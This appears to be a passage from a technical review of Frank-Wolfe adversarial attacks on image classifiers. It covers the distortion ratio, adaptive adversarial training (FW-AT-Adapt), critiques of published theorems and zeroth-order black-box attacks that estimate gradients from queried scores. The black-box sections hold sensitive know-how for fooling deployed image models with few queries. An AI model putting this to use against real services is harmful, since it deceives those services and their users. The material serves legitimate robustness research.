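Every sign change shortens the perturbation by an amount that depends only on the weights. The ratio is 1 exactly when no sign changes during the attack, and the attack then ends at the FGSM image regardless of the number of steps. Pixels with a zero derivative also lower the ratio, and the formula is not exact if the attacker clips the image to the legal pixel range.

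For two steps with $\gamma_1 = 2/3$, the weights are $1/3$ and $2/3$. A pixel whose sign stays the same ends at distance $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and one whose sign flips ends at $\varepsilon/3$. If $k$ of the $d$ signs flip,

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{4k}{d}\,\gamma_1(1-\gamma_1)} = \sqrt{1 - \frac89\cdot\frac kd}.$$

By Corollary 1, the two-step ratio depends only on how many signs change between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at the FGSM image. The ratio is 0.955 when the sign flips at 10% of the pixels and 0.856 when it flips at 30%.

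### Robust, standard and overfitted models

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. For all three architectures, the ratios were nearly maximal for the robust models, which were trained with ten-step PGD, and clearly lower for the standard models. By Theorem 1, gradient signs must have changed much more along the attack paths on the standard models. Robust models have a loss that is closer to linear within the ball, so most steps move toward nearly the same corner and averaging them has little effect.

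This also makes the Frank-Wolfe path on a robust model more like that of signed PGD. When the gradient signs hardly change, both attacks push most pixels towards the same ends of their intervals.

A 20-step ratio is not very sensitive to the first step, though. With the schedule $2/(k+2)$, the first answer has a weight of only $1/210$. If half the signs changed after the first step and none changed later, the ratio would still be 0.995. A near-maximal ratio therefore shows that the later answers agreed, but gives little evidence about the first one. In a two-step attack, the first answer has a third of the weight, so the ratio is much more sensitive to sign changes from the original gradient.

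The two-step ratio also reveals overfitting. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM for 30 epochs and measured the ratio on 1,000 validation images. Robustness peaked at epoch 15, when the ratios were high. Around epoch 23 the model began to overfit and the ratios shifted lower, and once it had fully overfit they clustered at low values. In overfitted models, more than 30% of the signs always changed between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in more robust models. A model trained on ten-step Frank-Wolfe attacks kept a high ratio throughout.

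The two-step attack fooled the model on only 16% of the images, so by its success rate alone the model would have seemed fairly robust. Pan's three-step PGD has the same weakness. The ratio still works because it compares the gradients at two points, whether or not the second point crosses the decision boundary. On an overfitted model, the gradient at the original image leads to a point that the model has learned to classify correctly, where the gradient points in a different direction.

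Pan's measurements fit this account. The cosine between the one-step attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts acknowledge that a related signal, the alignment between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, may separate overfitted models slightly better than the two-step ratio.

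### Why large PGD steps hide the signal

A signed PGD step of length $2\varepsilon$ or more puts every pixel with a nonzero derivative at one end of its interval. The ratio is therefore 1 on every model, even if all the signs change at every step.

Smaller steps restore some of the signal. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compare against PGD with a step length of $2.5\varepsilon/K$, which is $1.25\varepsilon$ for two steps. Starting from the original image, the first step puts every pixel on the boundary, and the second moves each flipped pixel to $0.25\varepsilon$ on the opposite side. The ratio is then $\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac kd}$, which gives 0.952 for 10% sign changes and 0.848 for 30%, almost the same as Frank-Wolfe's values.

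Frank-Wolfe is convenient but not necessary for the two-step check, since a trainer could run PGD and count sign changes directly. Its advantage is clearer on longer paths, because its ratio has an exact formula at any length, whereas clipping in PGD removes information about part of the path. For example, in a ten-step PGD run with steps of $0.25\varepsilon$, a pixel that moves the same way eight times in a row ends up on the boundary wherever it was before.

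### Adjusting the number of steps during training

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts turned the two-step check into a training method, FW-AT-Adapt. It requires a threshold $r$ and keeps a step count $K$ from one epoch to the next. Each epoch proceeds as follows:

1. For the first few batches, the trainer attacks with two Frank-Wolfe steps, updates the weights as usual, and records the average ratio.
2. If the average is above $r$, the trainer halves the previous epoch's $K$, rounding down but never going below one.
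3. Otherwise, the trainer adds two steps, up to a maximum of 15 in their experiments.
4. The remaining batches of the epoch use the new $K$.

The monitoring batches also train the network, so the check wastes almost no computation. The rule cuts large step counts faster than it raises them, so a model at eight steps drops to one after three epochs above the threshold, and one epoch below the threshold then raises the count to three.

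In their main experiments, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose a tolerable share of sign changes and converted it to a threshold with Corollary 1. With $\gamma_1 = 2/3$, a threshold of 0.900 corresponds to about 21% sign changes and 0.865 to about 28%. High thresholds made the step count climb steadily towards 15, while very low ones led mostly to one-step training. The best trade-offs over five runs came at about 0.90 for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and 0.88 for $16/255$. Those runs started with few steps and added a modest number later. The ratio tended to fall during training, so weak attacks were enough only early on. Wang and colleagues had found much the same when they used the Frank-Wolfe gap to control attack strength.

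Checking once per epoch could miss a fast collapse. An epoch in Pan's setup has about 383 batches, and the attack directions drift apart over 200 to 300, so if the drift starts just after one check, the model can collapse before the next. FW-AT-Adapt would then add steps, but these might not restore the lost robustness. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, however, report no catastrophic overfitting with their method.

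### What the theorems add

Two further theorems are meant to justify using fewer steps when the ratio is high. Theorem 2 takes a $K$-step attack with $\rho \ge \sqrt{1-\eta}$ and bounds its distance from any earlier point $\delta_{k_0}$ on the same path:

$$\frac{\|\delta_K - \delta_{k_0}\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d} \le C_{k_0,K}\,\sqrt\eta.$$

In words, if the final perturbation is nearly as long as possible, the later steps did not move it far. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts give the constants

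$$C_{1,K} = \sqrt{K-1}, \qquad C_{k_0,K} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_l \alpha_l^2\,\sum_j \tilde\alpha_j^2}{\alpha_0\alpha_1}}\quad\text{for } k_0 > 1,$$

where $\tilde\alpha_j$ are the weights of the $k_0$-step perturbation.

The first constant is too small for the usual schedule. In the two-step example with 10% sign changes, the last step covers a distance of 0.42 in these units, exceeding the stated bound of 0.30. For each pair of answers, the proof uses the smaller of two squared weights where the larger is required. Correcting this changes the constant to $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_0)/\alpha_0}$, which equals $\sqrt{K-1}$ only when all the weights are equal. With the schedule $2/(k+2)$ and ten steps, the corrected constant is 7.3, compared with the stated 3.

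The second constant is valid but large, about 14.6 for a ten-step attack and its two-step predecessor. Two perturbations in the ball are at most 2 apart in these units, so the bound is informative only if the ten-step ratio is above 0.99. The thresholds in the experiments were far below that and applied to the two-step ratio, which does not determine the ten-step ratio.

Theorem 3 carries the bound over to training. Suppose the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If the average ratio over a batch is at least $\sqrt{1-\eta}$, the weight gradients from the $K$-step and $k_0$-step attacks differ by at most

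$$L\,C_{k_0,K}\,\sqrt\eta\;\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

A high ratio would therefore mean that extra attack steps barely change the update. The bound has the same problem with its constants, and no value of $L$ is known for these networks. Theorem 1 is exact and explains what the ratio measures, but only experiments can support the claim that training can safely use fewer steps at a threshold like 0.9.

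### Accuracy and training time

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts started every run from a pretrained standard model and trained most of them for 30 epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. "Random start" is one-step FGSM training from a random point, and "gradient alignment" adds Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty.

| Data | Training method | Clean images | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
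| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 82.31 | 50.11 | 45.38 | 49.8 |
| | PGD, 5 steps | 82.46 | 49.88 | 45.46 | 28.3 |
| | PGD, 2 steps | 83.42 | 48.50 | 44.12 | 15.3 |
| | Random start | 78.38 | 40.64 | 35.97 | 11.1 |
| | Gradient alignment | 77.99 | 41.44 | 36.42 | 31.8 |
| | FW-AT-Adapt, $r = 0.865$ | 83.31 | 45.81 | 41.80 | 11.5 |
| | FW-AT-Adapt, $r = 0.900$ | 82.34 | 49.67 | 45.09 | 16.9 |
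| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 10 steps | 59.07 | 27.37 | 23.10 | 49.8 |
| | PGD, 2 steps | 60.65 | 26.20 | 21.99 | 15.3 |
| | Random start | 50.20 | 20.63 | 16.47 | 11.0 |
| | FW-AT-Adapt, $r = 0.830$ | 61.12 | 23.20 | 19.97 | 11.9 |
| | FW-AT-Adapt, $r = 0.899$ | 60.60 | 25.41 | 21.64 | 15.1 |

On CIFAR-10, FW-AT-Adapt comes within 0.3 points of the AutoAttack accuracy of ten-step PGD training in a third of the time. However, two-step PGD training comes within 1.3 points, and compared with it, FW-AT-Adapt gains one point under AutoAttack, loses one point on clean images and takes 10% longer. PGD training time rises by about 4.3 minutes per step, so the FW-AT-Adapt run with $r = 0.900$ probably averaged around 2.4 steps. The closest PGD baseline would be three steps, which the results table omits, but Tsiligkaridis and Roberts included it in their wider sweep and found that FW-AT-Adapt generally had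 the better trade-off.

On CIFAR-100 the advantage over two-step PGD disappears. FW-AT-Adapt with $r = 0.899$ takes almost the same time and scores 0.35 points lower under AutoAttack. These tables have no error bars, so neither a one-point gain nor a 0.35-point loss is firmly established.

The case for adapting the number of steps is stronger at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, where two steps are too few. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 24.76% after two-step PGD training (15.2 minutes), 29.57% after FW-AT-Adapt (22.4 minutes), 30.58% after five-step PGD training (28.2 minutes) and 31.29% after ten-step PGD training (49.8 minutes). FW-AT-Adapt is about 1.6 points above the 28.0% given by linear interpolation between the two-step and five-step results at 22.4 minutes. However, its clean accuracy is lower than that of five-step PGD training, at 58.46% compared with 61.72%. More steps also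 helped on CIFAR-100 at this radius, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.14% after two-step PGD training, 10.88% after five-step and 11.30% after ten-step.

The improvement over the one-step methods is large in all of these comparisons. FW-AT-Adapt with the lower threshold takes nearly the same training time as the one-step method with a random start, and beats it under AutoAttack by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. It also does better than its rivals in almost every case on a set of skin-lesion images at $224 \times 224$ pixels, and less clearly better on photographs of dogs. Both of these evaluations used only 50-step PGD.

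The gain comes from adapting the number of steps, not from Frank-Wolfe being a stronger training attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also compared plain Frank-Wolfe and PGD training at fixed step counts from 1 to 10, averaging three runs of 40 epochs, and found comparable robustness and training times. They did not run PGD with the same adaptive rule. It might do just as well, since a two-step PGD attack would give nearly the same signal.

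### Fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work still uses a single attack step and tries to prevent the collapse in other ways. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as noise-based methods and methods that adapt the step size.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, come closest to the distortion ratio. They also look for a geometric warning sign, but they take it from one gradient $g$:

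$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2.$$

This quantity ranges from 1, when only one pixel has a nonzero derivative, to $d$, when all derivatives have equal magnitude. For the earlier three-pixel gradient $(3, -1, 0.5)$, it is 1.98 out of a possible 3. The cosine of the angle between the best $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ steps is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$.

They hypothesize that training collapses when the gradient is concentrated but the $\ell_\infty$ attack still moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, however small its derivative. That would fit with the frequent sign changes in overfitted models, since a derivative near zero changes sign easily. They replace the signed step with the best step for an $\ell_p$ ball, which has the same closed form as the Frank-Wolfe LMO. On CIFAR-10, fixing $p$ at 32 or more delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, while lower fixed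 values prevented it but gave less robustness. The final method therefore lowers $p$ when the gradient is concentrated. Like FW-AT-Adapt, it uses gradient geometry to adjust the attack, but it changes the norm and always takes one step.

Other explanations concern what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), an overfitted model retains almost none of the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, like the planted pattern that controls a model's prediction in a backdoor attack.

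Pan locates the problem in the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so minimizing the training loss does little to move the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the network to the running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. This check measures robustness directly and needs no geometric signal, but it requires a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch.

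The one-step baselines have also become much stronger. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements more than twenty methods, though not FW-AT-Adapt, using the same architecture, schedule and data. The table combines some of its CIFAR-10 results with Pan's later result under the same protocol, again at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

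| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 33 minutes |
| Random start | 43.09 | 32 minutes |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99 | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33 | 116 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 117 minutes |

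The best one-step methods are within half a point of multi-step PGD with weight averaging, and on CIFAR-100 Pan's method is ahead, at 27.15% compared with 26.90%. On CIFAR-10, half the runs of Pan's method collapsed without its resets.

These accuracies are not comparable with the 45.09% for FW-AT-Adapt, which comes from a shorter training run that did not follow the benchmark's protocol. Weight averaging, for example, adds six points to the accuracy of PGD training in the benchmark, far more than the one point that separates FW-AT-Adapt from two-step PGD. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts argued in 2022 that one-step methods lagged far behind multi-step training. By 2026 most of that gap had closed at $8/255$, leaving an adaptive multi-step method much less room to improve on one-step methods.

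## Attacking without gradients

The attacks described so far compute gradients by backpropagation. A zeroth-order attacker sees only the model's output scores and has to estimate gradients by querying the model on slightly altered copies of the image. The Frank-Wolfe step can use these estimates directly, since the LMO accepts any vector in place of the gradient. But the model's owner can charge for queries or cap them, so the number of queries matters more than the number of iterations.

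### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct method measures one coordinate at a time. With a small probe length $\mu$, and $e_i$ again for the $i$-th coordinate direction, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{f(x+\mu e_i) - f(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu}\, e_i.$$

The estimate is deterministic. If the loss is $L$-smooth, the estimation error is at most $L\mu\sqrt d/2$, which is negligible when the probe length $\mu$ is small. But the estimate takes $2d$ queries, which is 1,568 for an MNIST image and 536,406 for a 299 × 299 colour photograph.

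Random directions let the attacker choose the number of queries. Chen and colleagues draw $b$ directions $u_i$ and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{c}{2\mu b}\sum_{i=1}^b \big(f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x-\mu u_i)\big)\,u_i,$$

with $c = d$ if the directions come uniformly from the unit sphere and $c = 1$ if their entries are independent standard normal numbers. Suppose the loss is linear near $x$, with gradient $g$. Then each pair of queries reveals the slope $\langle g, u_i\rangle$, and the pair contributes $c\,\langle g, u_i\rangle u_i$ to the average. In high dimensions this vector is nearly orthogonal to $g$, but its component along $g$ is never negative. The other components point in random directions and cancel on average, so the expected value is exactly $g$.

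They cancel slowly. A lemma in *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization* (Ye, Hang and colleagues, 2025) implies that with Gaussian directions the expected squared error is $(d+1)/b$ times the squared length of the gradient. The table gives this multiple for each kind of direction, again for a locally linear loss.

| Directions | Queries | Squared error | MNIST, $b = 25$ | ImageNet, $b = 25$ |
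| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All $d$ coordinates | $2d$ | 0 | – | – |
| Independent, from the sphere | $2b$ | $(d-1)/b$ | 31.3 | 10,728 |
| Independent, Gaussian | $2b$ | $(d+1)/b$ | 31.4 | 10,728 |
| Random but mutually orthogonal | $2b$ | $d/b - 1$ | 30.4 | 10,727 |

Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, use orthogonal directions because their measurements of the gradient don't overlap. This helps when the number of directions $b$ is a sizeable fraction of the dimension $d$, but hardly matters with 25 directions. At $b = d$ the error vanishes, whereas $d$ independently drawn directions still leave an error about as large as the gradient itself.

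Real losses are curved, which biases the estimate. Its expected value is the gradient of a smoothed loss $f_\mu$. For directions drawn from the sphere, $f_\mu(x)$ is the average of $f$ over the solid ball of radius $\mu$ around $x$, as Buzaglo and Kornowski define it. Chen and colleagues instead average over the surface of the sphere, which doesn't give the identity they need. The gradient of $f_\mu$ is the average gradient within the ball, so it differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most $L\mu$. Chen and colleagues' bound, $L\mu d/2$, is much looser.

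Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, use one-sided differences, $\big(f(x+\mu u) - f(x)\big)u/\mu$, with Gaussian $u$. If the scores contain no noise, all directions can share the query at $x$, and an estimate takes $b+1$ queries where the two-sided version takes $2b$. However, the curvature along $u$ no longer cancels. They bound the bias by $\tfrac{\mu}{2}L(d+3)^{3/2}$ and the mean squared length of a single-direction estimate by

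$$\frac{\mu^2}{2}L^2(d+6)^3 + 2(d+4)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2.$$

The curvature term shrinks as $\mu$ does, but no choice of $\mu$ removes the last term. Ye and colleagues point out that this remaining error is worse for constrained problems, because the gradient usually doesn't vanish at a solution on the boundary, so the noise persists however long the attack runs.

### The black-box Frank-Wolfe attack

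Chen and colleagues' black-box attack replaces the gradient in the white-box loop with an estimate $q_t$, so the momentum average becomes $m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,q_t$. Their tuned version uses 25 directions per step, a probe length of 0.01 and the step size $\gamma_t = 0.8/\sqrt t$, with $\beta = 0.99$ on MNIST and 0.999 on ImageNet. The early steps are much bigger than the white-box attack's were on ImageNet. After ten steps, the original image has only 0.3% of the weight in the weighted average that forms the current iterate, so the step size does little to keep the perturbation small.

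On the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the LMO uses only the signs of $m_t$, so the estimate's angle to the true gradient matters but its length does not. For a locally linear loss, the cosine of that angle is about $\sqrt{b/(b+d)}$. With $b = 25$ directions, the cosine is 0.18 on MNIST and just under 0.01 on ImageNet.

If the partial derivatives are roughly normally distributed across pixels, the cosine equals the noisy LMO's first-order decrease as a fraction of the exact LMO's, both measured from the original image. On ImageNet this fraction is about 1%. Barely more than half of the pixels (50.3%) move in the right direction, and the attack works only because there are so many pixels.

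Momentum steadied the LMO in the white-box attack, but here it combines gradient estimates from many steps. If the gradient changed little during a run of 308 steps and all the estimates had equal weight, $m_t$ would combine 7,700 directions and the cosine would rise to 0.17. On MNIST, 22 steps would combine 550 directions and raise the cosine to 0.64.

The algorithm as printed would not achieve this. It sets the initial average $m_{-1}$ to a separate estimate from 25 directions, and at $\beta = 0.999$ that estimate still has 73% of the weight after 308 steps. Its noise would outweigh everything the attacker learns later. Starting the average at zero fixes this, because the estimates then have nearly equal weights and the average's length doesn't affect the LMO's output. The attack's high success rate suggests that the experiments used a similar fix.

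Poor gradient estimates still let the attack succeed with fewer queries than good ones would. Running the white-box attack for its average number of steps with coordinate-wise gradient estimates would take roughly 2.6 million queries on ImageNet and 5,200 on MNIST. The attack with random directions took about 15,000 and 1,100.

### What Theorem 4.8 requires

Chen and colleagues prove that the black-box attack also converges at the rate $1/\sqrt T$. They add one assumption to those of the white-box theorem: the gradient at the all-zero image has length at most $G$. With the number of directions, the probe length and the step size set to

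$$b = Td, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d\sqrt T}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{h_0}{C_\beta L D^2 T}},$$

the expected value of the smallest Frank-Wolfe gap is at most

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt T}\Big(2\sqrt{C_\beta L h_0} + C_\beta\,(L + G + LD)\Big).$$

The constants $h_0$, $D$ and $C_\beta$ are the same as in the white-box theorem. The proof follows the white-box proof and adds the estimation error to each step. That error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/b}$, so choosing $b = Td$ makes it shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, as fast as the rest of the bound.

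The ImageNet attacks averaged 15,424 queries with directions drawn from the sphere. At two queries per direction and 25 directions per step, that is about 308 steps. For a run of that length, the theorem requires about 83 million directions per step, or 51 billion queries in total. The probe length it prescribes, 0.0000002, is also impractical because it changes a typical pixel by less than a billionth of the pixel range, and single-precision arithmetic would usually round that change away.

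Even this many queries would guarantee little. With $G = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and the illustrative constants used for the white-box theorem ($L = 1$, $h_0 = 10$), the bound reaches 1 after 3.6 billion steps, compared with 1.1 million for the white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues describe the query complexity as linear in $d$, because the total is $Tb = T^2d$. (They count one query per direction, although each needs two.) The linear scaling holds for a fixed number of steps $T$, but to reach a fixed gap, $T$ must also grow with the diameter $D$, which is $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ on an $\ell_\infty$ ball. If $L$ stays the same as images get larger, the term $LD$ eventually dominates, so the required $T$ grows like $d^2$ and the total number of queries like $d^5$.

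The proof also wrongly assumes that every attacked image lies within distance $D$ of the all-zero image, which it uses to bound the gradient throughout the threat set by $G + LD$. On ImageNet, $D$ is about 52, but a uniformly mid-grey photograph is 259 away from the all-zero image. Defining $G$ at the original image repairs the argument. The last step also omits a factor of $\sqrt2$, so some constants change slightly.

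The proof adds up the lengths of successive errors as if they all pointed the same way, which makes momentum appear to amplify noise. At $\beta = 0.999$ the factor $C_\beta$ is 2,001. But the errors are independent and mostly cancel. Sahu, Zaheer and Kar (2018), in *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization*, handle this better by tracking the squared error of a running average. If the newest estimate has weight $\rho_t$, its contribution to the squared error is multiplied by $\rho_t^2$, so a small weight suppresses its noise. This lets them prove convergence for a method that draws a single random direction per step.

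### Success rates and query counts

Chen and colleagues ran targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the same standard models as in their white-box experiments, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image. They compared Frank-Wolfe with two attacks by Ilyas and colleagues from 2018. NES-PGD estimates the gradient from Gaussian directions, much as Frank-Wolfe does, but takes signed PGD steps. The Bandit attack adds the prior knowledge that gradients change little from step to step and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives.

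| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Attack | Success | Queries, all images | Queries, successes only | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | NES-PGD | 96.8% | 5,349 | 3,871 | 0.2 |
| | Bandit | 86.1% | 8,689 | 2,020 | 4.8 |
| | Frank-Wolfe, sphere | 99.9% | 1,133 | 1,084 | 0.1 |
| | Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian | 99.9% | 1,144 | 1,095 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | NES-PGD | 88.0% | 26,303 | 23,065 | 85.1 |
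| | Bandit | 72.0% | 27,173 | 18,295 | 148.7 |
| | Frank-Wolfe, sphere | 97.2% | 15,424 | 14,431 | 62.1 |
| | Frank-Wolfe, Gaussian | 98.4% | 15,099 | 14,532 | 50.6 |

Success rates differed clearly in the black-box comparison, unlike in the white-box one. Frank-Wolfe fooled the model on 246 of 250 ImageNet images with Gaussian directions and 243 with directions from the sphere, compared with 220 for NES-PGD and 180 for Bandit.

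The averages over all images partly reflect the query limit, since a failed attack counts as 50,000 queries. Failures account for 14,000 of Bandit's average of 27,173 queries on ImageNet and 6,950 of its 8,689 on MNIST. A lower limit would shrink these penalties but cause more failures. The averages over successes favor attacks that fail on hard images, because those images are left out. Frank-Wolfe needed the fewest queries on both measures even though it succeeded on more images, which makes the result fairly convincing for these implementations.

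Chen and colleagues also plot the success rate against the number of queries. Bandit leads Frank-Wolfe at the start, on images that need few queries, but later falls behind even NES-PGD. They suggest that Bandit's assumptions about gradients are less accurate in targeted attacks, and they leave combining such priors with Frank-Wolfe for future work.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from the linear step rather than from tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned four settings for Frank-Wolfe (step size, momentum, number of directions and probe length), and a full search over their grid would cover 1,800 combinations. For NES-PGD and Bandit, they tuned only the learning rate, with ten values on MNIST, and took the other settings from the original papers.

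The momentum setting matters most, because NES-PGD, as run in these experiments, also used 25 finite-difference estimates per step but did not pool them across steps. Momentum had brought white-box PGD almost level with Frank-Wolfe on ImageNet, and it could well help more when the gradient estimates are noisy. The experiments don't include the natural control, a black-box PGD attack with tuned momentum.

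Frank-Wolfe's running times are shorter because it makes fewer queries. On ImageNet, it took 3.4 to 4.0 milliseconds per query and NES-PGD took 3.2, so avoiding the projection did not visibly reduce the time per query.

The two versions of Frank-Wolfe also probe the image at very different scales. A Gaussian direction on ImageNet is about 518 units long, so the same setting of 0.01 shifts a typical pixel by about 0.01, compared with 0.00002 for a direction from the unit sphere. Both work on this network. Against a service that rounds its scores, the shorter probe would often produce no change in the returned scores, and the attacker would do better with the Gaussian version or a longer probe.

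### Reducing the number of queries

Most later work concerns proofs, and measures progress by how the number of queries grows as the attacker asks for a smaller gap. Write $\tau$ for the gap the attacker wants to reach. (Papers usually call it $\epsilon$, but here that letter is the radius of the threat set.)

Balasubramanian and Ghadimi gave the first such analysis for Frank-Wolfe. Their method, like that of Chen and colleagues, controls the noise by averaging on the order of $Td$ directions at each of $T$ steps. Since $T$ grows like $1/\tau^2$, the total number of directions grows like $d/\tau^4$. Sahu and colleagues use only one direction per step and keep a running average, but the total grows faster, like $d^{4/3}/\tau^4$.

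Huang, Tao and Chen (2020), in *Accelerated Stochastic Gradient-free and Projection-free Methods*, bring the total down to $d/\tau^3$ with variance reduction. The idea is to estimate how the gradient changes between steps, which is easier than estimating the whole gradient again. Every so often the attacker computes an accurate estimate. In between, the update is

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac1b\sum_{j=1}^b\big(\hat g_j(x_t) - \hat g_j(x_{t-1})\big),$$

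where both estimates in each bracket use the same image and the same random direction. Because $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are close together, most of the noise appears in both estimates and cancels. Huang and colleagues also give a version without the periodic refresh,

$$v_t = \hat g(x_t) + (1-\rho_t)\big(v_{t-1} - \hat g(x_{t-1})\big),$$

which slowly forgets old errors. It still needs about $d/\tau^3$ queries with coordinate-wise estimates, but $d^{3/2}/\tau^3$ with one random direction at a time. Both versions add a form of momentum that mixes several sequences of iterates.

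These rates are for problems where every step draws fresh images at random. For a fixed set of $n$ images, Huang and colleagues reach $d\sqrt n/\tau^2$. An attack on a single image is the case $n = 1$, where this rate is $d/\tau^2$, compared with Chen and colleagues' $d/\tau^4$. The rate improves because coordinate-wise estimates take $2d$ queries per step regardless of $T$, while Theorem 4.8 requires $2Td$. A run of 308 steps on ImageNet would then take 165 million queries instead of 51 billion, which is still more than 10,000 times what the attack actually used.

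Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid coordinate-wise gradients altogether. Their estimator measures the slope of the loss along $b$ random directions, compares it with the slope that the current estimate $g_t$ predicts, and corrects the difference. Apart from curvature errors, the update is

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \frac{1}{d+b+1}\sum_{i=1}^b \langle \nabla f(x_{t+1}) - g_t,\ u_i\rangle\, u_i.$$

The noise is now proportional to the remaining error, so it disappears as $g_t$ improves, even if the gradient stays large. For $n$ images they also use difference updates like those above. The total is $d^{3/2}\sqrt n/\tau^2$ if the average loss is sufficiently smoother than the individual losses, and $d^{3/2}n/\tau^2$ otherwise. This grows faster with $d$ than the total of Huang and colleagues, but each step requires less work.

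| Method | How it handles noise | Fresh images at each step | $n$ fixed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | order $Td$ directions per step | – | $dn/\tau^4$ |
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | order $Td$ directions per step | $d/\tau^4$ | – |
| Sahu and colleagues | running average, one direction per step | $d^{4/3}/\tau^4$ | – |
| Huang and colleagues | estimates of the gradient's change | $d/\tau^3$ | $d\sqrt n/\tau^2$ |
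| Ye and colleagues | corrections to the remaining error | – | $d^{3/2}\sqrt n/\tau^2$ |

In a short attack, how much the correction method helps depends heavily on the image size. If the gradient stayed fixed, each step would reduce the expected squared error by a fraction $b/(d+b+1)$. With 25 directions, that fraction is 3.1% on MNIST, so the error would halve in 22 steps, about the length of an average attack. On ImageNet it is 0.009%, and halving the error would take about 370,000 queries.

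The LMO needs only a good direction, which is easier to estimate. Starting from $g_0 = 0$, the corrected estimate would reach a cosine of about 0.71 with the MNIST gradient after 22 steps, compared with 0.64 for the plain average. On ImageNet, both would be at 0.17 after 308 steps. The attack samples so few of the 268,203 dimensions there that combining the measurements more cleverly can't add much. Priors like Bandit's seem more promising for large images because they reduce the number of unknowns.

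### Projection needs about as many queries

None of these savings is specific to Frank-Wolfe. Rando and colleagues apply variance reduction to a projected gradient method. For $n$ images, it needs on the order of $dn^{2/3}/\tau^2$ queries to reduce the length of the gradient mapping, the stationarity measure for projected methods, to $\tau$. (They state the rate for the squared length, as $dn^{2/3}$ divided by the target.) For a single image, this rate depends on $d$ and $\tau$ in the same way as Huang and colleagues' rate, though the two stationarity measures are not interchangeable.

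Buzaglo and Kornowski compare a projection-based and a projection-free method on equal terms, for losses with kinks. Both methods use two-point estimates, which smooth the loss, so even when $f$ has kinks, the ball average $f_\mu$ has a Lipschitz gradient, with a constant of order $\sqrt d/\mu$ times the largest slope of $f$. Each method needs on the order of $d/(r\tau^3)$ queries, where $r$ is the radius within which the stationarity measure may average gradients.

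The projection-free bound has an extra factor $D^3$ only because it bounds the gap, which scales with the diameter. Converting the projection-based guarantee into a bound on the gap produces the same factor. A 2026 lower bound for the projection measure matches the rate up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do substantially better on every such problem.

The two methods have matching query counts but differ in how much they compute between queries. The basic projection-free method makes on the order of $d^2/\tau^5$ LMO calls, while the other makes on the order of $d/\tau^3$ projections. Averaging $d$ estimates at a time removes the dependence on $d$ from both of these counts without using more queries, but the LMO count still grows faster as $\tau$ shrinks. On an $\ell_\infty$ ball, where both operations take little computation, this theory gives no reason to choose Frank-Wolfe. The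 theory is also far from practical attacks, since with the constants used earlier, the theorem's parameters require about 9 quadrillion queries on ImageNet.

### Single-image and universal attacks

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on standard models for MNIST (99.16% accuracy) and CIFAR-10 (93.07%). The attacks were untargeted and minimized the probability of the true label. For single images, they compared their coordinate-wise method with Chen and colleagues' attack on 1,000 MNIST images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 100 CIFAR-10 images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The loss fell faster with the coordinate-wise method on both datasets.

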